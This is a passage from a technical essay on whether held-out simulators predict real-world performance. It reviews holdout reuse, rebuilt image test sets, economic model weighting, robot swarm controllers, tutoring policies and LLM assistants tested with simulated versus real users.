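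An assumption shared by training and test partners can do more harm than that. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, a 2023 paper on the same game, describes an AI cook whose training partners used various strategies but all aimed for the highest score. When paired with a person who disliked onions and was making tomato soup, the AI cook added onions and made the soup worthless. Holding out some of the training partners for a test wouldn't have exposed this, because they were also playing for the highest score. *BCR-DRL* (2024) used the human models from 2019 for its main tests and a deliberately synthetic partner, with more random behaviour and timing, to test generalization. Such a partner may be less realistic, but it can reveal errors shared by two halves of one dataset.

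### What happens when designers reuse a test

The sampling argument applies to a model chosen before anyone sees its test score. In practice, designers see the score, revise the model and test it again. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the danger with a simulation Freedman published in 1983. He selected the variables that seemed to predict an outcome, then ran a regression with them on the same data. The regression showed significant relationships, although none existed.

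Dwork and colleagues measure this leak by counting the answers that designers could have received. Suppose that any given bad policy has a probability of at most β of passing the test. After k pass-or-fail answers, the designers have seen one of $2^k$ possible sequences, and each could have led them to a different policy. The chance that they end up with a bad policy that passes is therefore at most

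$$2^k\beta$$

For a model chosen without using the test set, the chance that 10,000 test examples overstate its accuracy by 2 percentage points or more is at most $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03%. If the model is chosen using seven pass-or-fail answers from the test set, the bound is multiplied by the 128 possible sequences of answers, but stays below 5%. A score rounded to the nearest percentage point can reveal nearly as much as seven such answers, because it has 101 possible values. Pass-or-fail answers reveal less when nearly all of them are the same. For example, ten answers with at most one failure can occur in only 11 ways, instead of 1,024.

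Unlike a test set, a held-out simulator can be run with new random seeds each time, so designers can't tune the policy to chance events in particular runs. They can still tune it to the simulator's fixed assumptions, and for these β may be large. In the detection example from the previous section, each held-out simulator had a 20% chance of sharing the error that the policy exploited, so β is 20%. The bound is then 40% after one answer and 80% after two, and after three it guarantees nothing. This is a worst case, because real designers rarely use the answers so efficiently, but more runs in the same simulator wouldn't lower the bound.

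Dwork and colleagues also devised Thresholdout, a way to reuse a test set safely. Designers never see the test set directly. They submit a model, and a program compares its average scores on the training and test sets. If the two are close, for instance within about 0.01, the program returns the training score, so the designers learn only that the model hasn't overfitted. Otherwise, it returns the test score with random noise added. After doing this a fixed number of times, it stops returning scores altogether. The number of models it can score accurately grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as the number of overfitted models grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a method meant to handle a wider range of hypotheses. Researchers explore freely on one dataset, then confirm their findings on another before they publish.

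The guarantee for Thresholdout doesn't carry over to simulators. It requires independent draws from the target distribution, and a team with three simulators has at most three draws. Thresholdout also treats a gap between the training and holdout scores as a sign of overfitting, but two simulators can score even a sound policy differently. Two precautions are still worth copying: asking for pass-or-fail results instead of detailed scores, and setting a limit on the number of tests in advance.

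### Rebuilt image test sets

Reusing test sets has done less damage in image classification than this theory might suggest. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. They took new images from the original sources and followed the original selection and labelling procedures as closely as they could.

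Recht and colleagues tested existing CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models on new test images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 83% to 72%. Sampling error was only about 1 point, too small to explain these drops. They divide the rest of the drop into an adaptivity gap, which comes from tuning models to the old test images, and a distribution gap, which comes from differences between the old and new images.

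Models with higher original accuracy lost less on the new test sets. On CIFAR-10, the best model lost 2.9 points and the worst lost 12.5. Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the order of the models hardly changed. If tuning were mainly responsible for the losses, the most recent models should have lost the most, since researchers had tuned them to the old test set for longest. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest images they had collected.

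Later work supports this reading. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom et al., 2020) attributed most of the ImageNet drop to a bias in how the new images were selected, leaving about 3.6 of 11.7 points unexplained. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions, where entrants tune their models to a public ranking but a separate test set decides the winner. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

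These findings suggest that checking a held-out score a few times need not ruin a test. They also confirm that a raw drop in score is hard to interpret, since a small change in how people selected images lowered every model's score by several points. But they give no reason to expect policies to keep their ranking in a second simulator, because the new image sets imitated the old ones, whereas a good held-out simulator differs from the training simulator on purpose. The rankings of interest-rate rules and conversation policies have often changed between simulators.

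### How quickly a policy adapts to a held-out simulator

Policy optimization can leak information about a held-out simulator faster than image research leaked information about its test sets. If a team saves 1,000 versions of a policy during training and keeps the one that scores best in the held-out simulator, that choice can leak about 10 bits, as much as ten pass-or-fail results. Diagnosing a failure and correcting the training simulator to match the held-out one may leak even more.

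Other features slow the leak of information from the held-out simulator. An interest-rate rule with three coefficients can't adapt to many peculiarities of a simulator, whereas a neural network can. Moving a policy into another team's simulator may take weeks of work, which limits the number of attempts. Some of that information is also harmless, because if the held-out simulator correctly models something the training simulator gets wrong, a policy revised in response should do better in reality too.

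Nobody seems to have measured the balance of these effects, so a team should at least keep a dated log of every held-out score anyone has seen and every change that followed. Memory is too unreliable to replace such a log. For example, Singh described one decision rule as registered in advance, then withdrew that description after finding that the rule was added to the project's records 2.9 hours after the runs it governed had finished.

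### Dividing simulators between training and testing

Adding a simulator to training makes the policy more robust to that simulator's assumptions, but the team can then no longer use it as a test. Levin and Williams had eight models of the economy, so they could optimize their interest-rate rules on three and test them on the other five. A team with only three simulators has to choose between training on more of them and keeping more for testing.

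There is a good case for training on more of the available simulators. Carroll and colleagues propose training with a population of human models, which need not be accurate individually if together they cover the range of human behaviour. But unless the team holds one simulator back, it can't tell whether training produced a generally robust policy or one that only suits the simulators it has seen. Close relatives of the original training simulator are the best ones to add to training, because they would make weak tests anyway. The team loses more by training on the simulator that differs most, because that one would make a stronger test.

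Leave-one-simulator-out rotation is a compromise. The team optimizes a policy on all but one simulator, scores it in the one left out, and repeats this until each simulator has been left out once. For example, the disputed tax rate from an earlier section could be tested with three simulators that have elasticities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, with the existing rate of 40% as the baseline. Each time, the government picks the rate that minimizes the larger of its regrets in the two training simulators.

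| Elasticity in the simulator left out | Rate chosen on the other two | Change in revenue from the baseline in the simulator left out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | +42% |
| 0.3 | 69% | +28% |
| 0.6 | 78% | −21% |

The last row shows that choosing a rate this way can lose revenue if people respond more strongly than in any training simulator. Without the rotation, the government would have optimized on all three simulators, chosen 69%, and had no simulator left to test it on.

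But the rotation tests the method of choosing a rate, not the rate the government finally adopts. If the government optimizes on all three simulators, it still gets 69%, and no simulator is left to test that rate. The three results also aren't independent, because any two of the training sets share a simulator. And if the government keeps changing its method until the rotation gives good results, it has tuned the method to all three simulators. Simulators with a common ancestor should be left out together, because training on a close relative of the test simulator makes the test too easy. Singh held out whole episodes for the same reason.

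A stricter arrangement is a sealed simulator, which another party keeps and the designers never see. Recht and colleagues note that the creators of an image dataset could have split it randomly into two test sets and hidden one for several years, but knew of no such split for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For policies, a regulator or an independent research group could hold the simulator. The holder would publish the inputs, actions, units and time step so that designers could prepare a compatible policy, and would run the baseline policy to check the connection. The designers would then submit one frozen policy, and the holder would report whether it met a threshold set in advance.

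A bare "fail" doesn't help the designers improve the policy, but if the holder of the sealed simulator explains the failure, that simulator becomes part of the design process and the next policy needs a new one. A sealed simulator is therefore best used for the final decision on whether to use a policy, after the designers have learned what they can from other simulators.

### Weighting simulators by their forecasting record

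A team that trains on several simulators must also decide how much each should count. Equal weights are simple, but they give a poor simulator as much influence as a good one. Deák, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *All models are wrong but all can be useful*, weight models by how well they have forecast the economy. If $p_i(y_t)$ is the probability density that model i gave in advance to the outcome $y_t$, the weights $w_i$ are the non-negative numbers adding up to 1 that maximize

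$$\sum_t \log\sum_i w_i\,p_i(y_t)$$

The result is called a prediction pool. The usual alternative, Bayesian model averaging, weights each model by the probability that it is the true one, given the data. As data accumulate, it tends to give nearly all the weight to a single model, even if every model is wrong.

A small example shows the difference. Over 100 quarters, 80 are calm and 20 are in crisis. Model 1 gives what happens a probability of 0.8 in each calm quarter and 0.1 in each crisis quarter. Model 2 gives it 0.4 and 0.5. Starting from even odds, Bayesian averaging favours model 1 by more than ten billion to one. The prediction pool maximizes

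$$80\log(0.4+0.4w)+20\log(0.5-0.4w)$$

where w is the weight on model 1. The solution is w = 0.8, so model 2 keeps a weight of 20% because it is better in a crisis.

Deák and colleagues applied the method to three models of the US economy. One was the Smets–Wouters model, and the other two added financial frictions to it, one between households and banks and the other between banks and the firms that borrow from them. They re-estimated the models as each year of data came in and scored forecasts up to eight quarters ahead. The prediction pool gave the Smets–Wouters model a weight of 63%, the household–bank model 37% and the bank–firm model 0%. Bayesian averaging gave them 0.6%, 99.4% and 0%.

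They then optimized an interest-rate rule for each set of weights and measured its gain over the estimated historical rule as a percentage of household consumption. Under the pool's weights, the pool's rule gains 0.068% and the Bayesian rule about 0.060%. Under the Bayesian weights, the Bayesian rule gains 0.050% and the pool's rule only 0.039%. Each rule beats the other under the weights used to optimize it, so these averages can't show which method is better.

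The bank–firm model allows a fairer comparison. It can act as a held-out simulator because it had no weight in either average and so no direct influence on either rule. In this model, the pool's rule gains 0.110% and the Bayesian rule 0.096%, while the best rule for the model gains 0.117%. This favours the prediction pool, but it is a single comparison, in a model closely related to the other two and estimated from the same data. The rule optimized on the Smets–Wouters model alone does slightly better than the pool's rule, gaining 0.112%.

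Deák and colleagues argue that without weights based on forecasting records, a rule could look robust by doing well in most models while failing in the one that best fits the data. The concern is reasonable, but a forecasting record measures accuracy under past policies, so Lucas's warning applies to it too. The record can also obscure a model's strengths. The bank–firm model's forecasts improved markedly relative to the other models' during the 2007–2009 financial crisis, but the model had already fallen so far behind that its weight stayed at zero.

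## Whether held-out simulators predict results in the real world

To test whether held-out scores predict how new policies will do, researchers have to run the same policies in a held-out simulator and outside simulation. There is little such evidence for economic policies. For instance, Zheng and colleagues tested their tax schedule on people but not in another team's simulator. More evidence comes from robotics, teaching and conversation systems.

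A team can use a held-out score to reject bad policies, to estimate how well a policy will perform, or to rank several good ones. These uses require different kinds of accuracy. Suppose that held-out simulator B has an error b that affects all policies equally, and an error e(π) that is peculiar to policy π:

$$J_B(\pi)=J_{\text{real}}(\pi)+b+e(\pi)$$

An estimate of performance is accurate only if b and e(π) are both small or happen to cancel out. When the team compares two policies, b always cancels out:

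$$J_B(\pi)-J_B(\pi')=\left[J_{\text{real}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi')\right]+\left[e(\pi)-e(\pi')\right]$$

A held-out simulator ranks two policies correctly as long as its errors on them don't differ enough to reverse the real difference in performance. A bad policy is usually far worse than the baseline, so even a crude simulator may reject it. Good policies often perform almost equally well, so small errors can put them in the wrong order.

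### A thousand robot controllers

*On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* (Ligot and Birattari, 2022) collects 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies. The policy here is the controller, the program that every robot in a swarm runs. The controllers came from 18 design methods and covered 45 missions, such as gathering on one of two black patches or carrying virtual items to a nest. The designers had all used the same training simulator and then tested the controllers on swarms of small two-wheeled robots.

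Ligot and Birattari compared the real scores with predictions from three sources: the training simulator, an alternative simulator that they had chosen in earlier work, and alternatives drawn at random from a range. These alternatives are the pseudo-realities mentioned earlier. If $\hat\theta$ is the predicted score and θ the real one, the error is

$$\left(\frac{\hat\theta-\theta}{\theta}\right)^2$$

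They also took 43,520 pairs of controllers and checked how often each source correctly predicted which one did better in reality. They define regret as the share of the better controller's real score that a team would lose by following the prediction.

| Measure | Training simulator | Chosen alternative | One random alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median error, all controllers | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
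| Median error, neural networks | almost 26 | 1.0 | 1.58 |
| Median error, modular controllers | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Median error, human designs | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Better controller picked, all pairs | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| Better controller picked, same family | 45.1% | 46.0% | 44.9% |
| Better controller picked, different families | 51.0% | 67.3% | 60.4% |
| Average regret, all pairs | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

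Because the error is squared, a median of 1.0 means that half the predictions were off by at least the full real score. With the chosen alternative, the median prediction was off by about half the real score. This is a large improvement in estimating performance, but comparing two controllers in the same simulator identified the better one only 54% of the time, and about 50% would be expected by chance.

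Nearly all the improvement in the estimates came from neural networks, which made up 49% of the controllers. Their median error of 26 in the training simulator means that the predicted score was about six times the real one. The simplest of these networks connect 25 inputs, mostly sensor readings, directly to the two wheel speeds, and an evolutionary search tunes all 50 connections. These networks can respond to details of the simulated sensors that real sensors don't reproduce. A modular controller combines a few ready-made behaviours, such as exploring or moving towards light, and switches between them under set conditions. It has fewer ways to fit errors in the simulator, and the training simulator already predicted its score fairly well, so the alternatives could improve the estimate only a little.

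An invented example shows why better estimates need not produce better rankings.

| Controller | Real score | Training simulator | Held-out simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Neural network 1 | 3 | 20 | 8 |
| Neural network 2 | 4 | 18 | 7 |

The held-out simulator removes most of the overestimate for both networks. It also correctly ranks the modular controller first, unlike the training simulator. But it still ranks the two networks in the wrong order, because removing an overestimate they share hardly changes the difference between them.

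The real data follow this pattern. The chosen alternative was right about 67% of pairs from different families, such as a neural network and a modular controller, but no better than a coin toss on pairs from the same family. Same-family pairs were 62% of the total, so they dominate the overall figure. (Ligot and Birattari give the share of mixed pairs as 48%, but it must be 38%, which also reproduces their overall averages.)

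Dividing the average regret by the share of wrong choices gives the average loss from a wrong choice. This was nearly half of the better controller's real score, so the mistakes were not limited to controllers with similar scores. However, most of the controllers had only one trial on real robots, so some of the apparent differences between them are probably due to luck, which even a better simulator could not have predicted.

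### How different the alternative simulators were

The alternative simulators are versions of the same program as the training simulator. They have the same simulated physics and list of sensors, and differ only in five noise settings. The chosen alternative makes the wheel speeds three times as noisy and the light sensors 18 times as noisy. It also raises the probability that a robot fails to locate a neighbour from 0.85 to 0.90, and leaves the other two settings unchanged. The study is therefore weak evidence about simulators built by separate teams, which might expose more errors but might also add larger errors of their own.

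The alternative simulators were also based partly on real-robot results. In an earlier experiment, neural networks had outperformed modular controllers in simulation but done worse on real robots. Ligot and Birattari adjusted the simulator's noise by trial and error until it reproduced this rank inversion, and they set the range for the random alternatives in the same way. The later test covers many more methods and missions, so its results are not circular. But the alternatives were best at distinguishing controllers from different families, which is what they had been adjusted to do.

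Using more alternatives helped only up to a point. When Ligot and Birattari took the median prediction of 50 random alternatives, the error fell from 0.41 to about 0.30, and the share of correct choices rose from 51% to 53%. With 500 alternatives, the share of correct choices fell slightly, and no number of random alternatives beat the single chosen one. One would expect this from simulators that differ only in their noise settings. The distance between an alternative's settings and the training simulator's also had almost no linear correlation with the alternative's accuracy.

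Ligot and Birattari tested whether the chosen alternative predicted better simply because it was more realistic. They designed 80 new controllers, half in the original training simulator and half in the alternative, and ran them all on real robots. If the alternative were more realistic, controllers designed in it should have lost less of their score in reality, but the differences were no larger than chance could explain. Modular controllers lost 29% of their simulated score when designed in the original simulator and 25% when designed in the alternative. Neural networks lost 81% and 86%, respectively.

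The study's best evidence for held-out testing is that the same simulator gave much better estimates for neural networks designed elsewhere than for those designed in it. The simulator was apparently a better test for networks from elsewhere because the search that produced them could not exploit it.

### Teaching policies and student models

In educational software, a policy decides which exercise a student gets next, and a student model predicts how the student learns from it. Trying a new policy on a class is expensive and often shows no improvement, so researchers first estimate its effect with simulated students. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017) warn in *Robust Evaluation Matrix* that these estimates can be too optimistic. They score each policy on student models other than the one used to derive it, which produces a table of policies and student models like the tables for interest-rate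 rules.

Two case studies, one on a computer tutor for fractions and one on a concept-learning task from earlier research, show that the matrix could flag a policy that may not help actual students and could also identify one that may. They illustrate how to use the method, but two cases are too few to show how often its results would be right.

The strictest way to use such a matrix is to prefer a new policy only if it wins under every student model. This rule protects students from bad policies but also rejects many good ones. Suppose a good policy wins under each model with probability 0.8, a bad one with probability 0.3, and the models' errors are independent.

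| Rule with five student models | Good policy passes | Bad policy passes |
|---|---|---|
| Win under all five | 33% | 0.2% |
| Win under at least four | 74% | 3.1% |

The looser rule makes more sense if an experiment is cheap and harmless, because the strict rule would discard two-thirds of the good policies before any student tried them. If the software will go straight into schools, the strict rule is easier to defend. Shared errors would make a bad policy more likely to pass under either rule.

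### Assistants that people compared

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* reports an experiment that tested simulator-trained policies with real users. The researchers trained copies of one small language model as assistants, each with a different simulated user. Three of the simulated users were a language model playing a role. The first had only general instructions, the second began with real people's opening messages, and the third received personas such as an impatient user. The fourth simulated user was the same language model fine-tuned to imitate the users in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

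The researchers then scored every assistant with every simulated user, and with a held-out simulated user fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations. They also used WildBench, in which an assistant writes the next reply in a recorded conversation and other language models check it against a list of requirements. Finally, 283 people each worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

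| Assistant trained with | Score with the basic role-playing user | Score with the held-out user | WildBench requirements met | People preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No simulated user | 68.5 | 61.1 | 51.1% | |
| Basic role-playing user | 88.5 | 73.0 | 53.6% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing user with real openings | 87.6 | 74.7 | 56.6% | not tested |
| Role-playing user with personas | 87.6 | 76.8 | 57.7% | not tested |
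| Fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.8 | 61.5% | 58.1% |

The four trained assistants performed almost equally well with the basic role-playing user. The held-out user showed clear differences between them and ranked all five assistants in the same order as WildBench. People also favored the top-ranked assistant, which was trained with the fine-tuned user, preferring it to the one trained with the basic role-playing user in 57.3% of comparisons. This supports using a held-out simulated user to rank assistants, although people compared only three of them.

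The held-out score was a badly misleading estimate of improvement. All five simulated users scored the assistant trained with the basic role-playing user 12 to 20 points above the untrained one, but people showed no preference between the two (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%).

The disagreement may come from the judges rather than the simulated users, because the same two language models apparently graded the conversations in both training and these tests. On WildBench, which used other judges, this assistant beat the untrained one in only 55.4% of comparisons. The people also had different tasks from the simulated users, which could explain some of the disagreement.

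A team's decision would have depended on how it scored the test. With the held-out user, the assistant trained with the basic role-playing user beat the untrained baseline by 19%, so a team that looked only at this gain would have approved it. But the assistant's regret compared with the best assistant in the table rose from 0.2% with the user it was trained on to 12% with the held-out user. That increase would have been a warning that its success depended on the training simulator.

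The human result also may not generalize beyond writing, the only kind of task people worked on. On WildBench, the two assistants that people compared directly differed most on creative writing and did not differ significantly on mathematics or coding. The held-out user and WildBench both come from WildChat, as does the fine-tuned training user, so they probably favour the assistant trained with that user. The people in the study are a more independent check, and they preferred that assistant by a smaller margin than WildBench suggests.

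### Simulated and real customers

Other studies from 2026 measured how well simulated users predict an assistant's success rate. They used τ-bench, in which an assistant has to resolve a customer's request by changing records in a database. τ-bench can score conversations with people and with simulated customers in the same way, by comparing the final records with the correct ones. None of the studies trained an assistant with the simulated customers, so they measured the simulators' errors before any search could exploit them.

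*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people playing the customer across all 165 tasks. The assistant, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. With most of the general-purpose language models as the customer, it succeeded more often than it did with people, so agreement between simulators was again misleading.

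Zhou and colleagues attribute the overestimate to simulated customers being too easy to serve. These customers often give all the necessary details at once and stay calm when the assistant makes a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of messages from people.

Four models specialized for imitating people erred in the opposite direction, with lower success rates than real customers. Zhou and colleagues think these models had trouble following complicated instructions. One of them, UserLM-8b, sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. It was trained on real users' messages, much like the fine-tuned user that produced the best writing assistant. A simulated user trained this way can therefore help train an assistant for open-ended writing but be unsuitable for estimating success on tasks with detailed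 instructions.

To measure the accuracy of the predicted success rates, Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into levels of difficulty. If $w_d$ is the share of tasks at level d, and $p_{\text{sim}}(d)$ and $p_{\text{human}}(d)$ are the success rates with simulated and real customers, the calibration error is

$$\sum_d w_d\left|p_{\text{sim}}(d)-p_{\text{human}}(d)\right|$$

Among the main models Zhou and colleagues report, the error ranged from 0.096 for GPT-4o to 0.220 for a specialized model. The error between separate groups of people was 0.081. Simulated customers could hardly be expected to do better, so GPT-4o came close to the best possible result on this measure, even though its messages were unlike people's. In a small trial on 50 tasks, they also instructed another model to behave more like the people they had observed. Some of its habits became more human, but its calibration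 error rose from 0.18 to 0.29, so more human behavior evidently doesn't guarantee more accurate predictions.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at who the customers were. They first ran each shopping task five times, with GPT-4o as both assistant and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible success rate from 0% to 100%, and gave them to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

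The researchers chose the tasks in a way that made the average success rate with the simulated customer 50%. With US participants it was 45.2%. These averages are close because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. On tasks where the assistant had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

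Chance explains some of the error on the hardest tasks. An assistant that really succeeds 20% of the time will fail five times in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so some tasks probably looked impossible only by chance. Chance can't easily explain the large overestimate in the middle of the range.

The predictions were also better for some people than for others. Among US participants, the assistant succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. In the oldest age group, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. A team that relied on the average could approve an assistant that works much less well for one group of customers.

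Simulated customers were also misleading about why conversations failed. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the assistant alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers, but for only 24% of those with people. In 62% of the failures with people, the customer had made the mistake, for example by misunderstanding the task or completing only part of it. Designers who studied only the simulated failures might focus on correcting the assistant's errors when helping customers avoid mistakes would do more good.

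Results can also depend heavily on which model plays the customer. In Zhu, Tan and colleagues' *RealUserSim* (2026), GPT-4.1 succeeded in 51% to 77% of the shopping tasks, depending on which of six models played the customer. The researchers then gave the simulated customers personas based on real users. Whether this made the tasks harder also depended on the model. The success rate fell with four of the models, by up to 15.5 points, and rose with the other two, by up to 5.7 points, for an average fall of 3.5 points.

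A simulator that accurately predicts the benchmark's success rate may still not predict whether customers are satisfied. In Zhou and colleagues' study, of the conversations that the program had marked as failures, people judged 70.6% to be successful. Of those it had marked as successes, people judged 33% to be failures or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement arises because the program cannot distinguish a correct refusal from a failed attempt.

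### Rejecting, estimating and ranking

The evidence best supports using held-out simulators to reject bad policies. The chosen swarm simulator often predicted correctly that a neural network would do worse than a modular controller, while the training simulator's predictions were no better than chance. But passing a held-out test does not prove that a policy is beneficial, as the assistant trained with the basic role-playing user shows. In the older dialogue experiments, policies that did badly with unfamiliar simulated users often did much better with people, so a fixed cutoff score would have ruled out some usable policies.

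When a policy has exploited its training simulator, held-out simulators can give considerably better estimates of its performance, but those estimates may still be poor. For the swarm's neural networks, the median error fell from almost 26 to 1.0, which is still as large as the real score. The customer-service studies show that estimates can be off by 10 points or more even for an assistant that nobody optimized in the simulator. A team predicting how much revenue a tax will raise, or how many customers an assistant will help, needs real data to check a held-out simulator's estimate before relying on it.

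The evidence on ranking is mixed. Held-out scores ranked the six dialogue policies from 2019 in nearly the same order as people did, and they ranked the writing assistants correctly. They were useless for ranking swarm controllers from the same family. One possible reason for the difference is that the simulated users differed in how they behaved, while the swarm simulators differed only in noise. Another is that the dialogue policies were easier to rank, because some did much better than others with people. Neither study shows that held-out scores can rank policies that are all good. The customer-service comparisons provide no evidence on ranking, because each tested only one assistant with people.

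Better evidence on ranking would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly this many real trials of each policy:

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Checking whether the simulator ranked two policies correctly takes about 60 real-world trials of each if they succeed 90% and 70% of the time, but about 3,200 of each if the rates are 92% and 90%.
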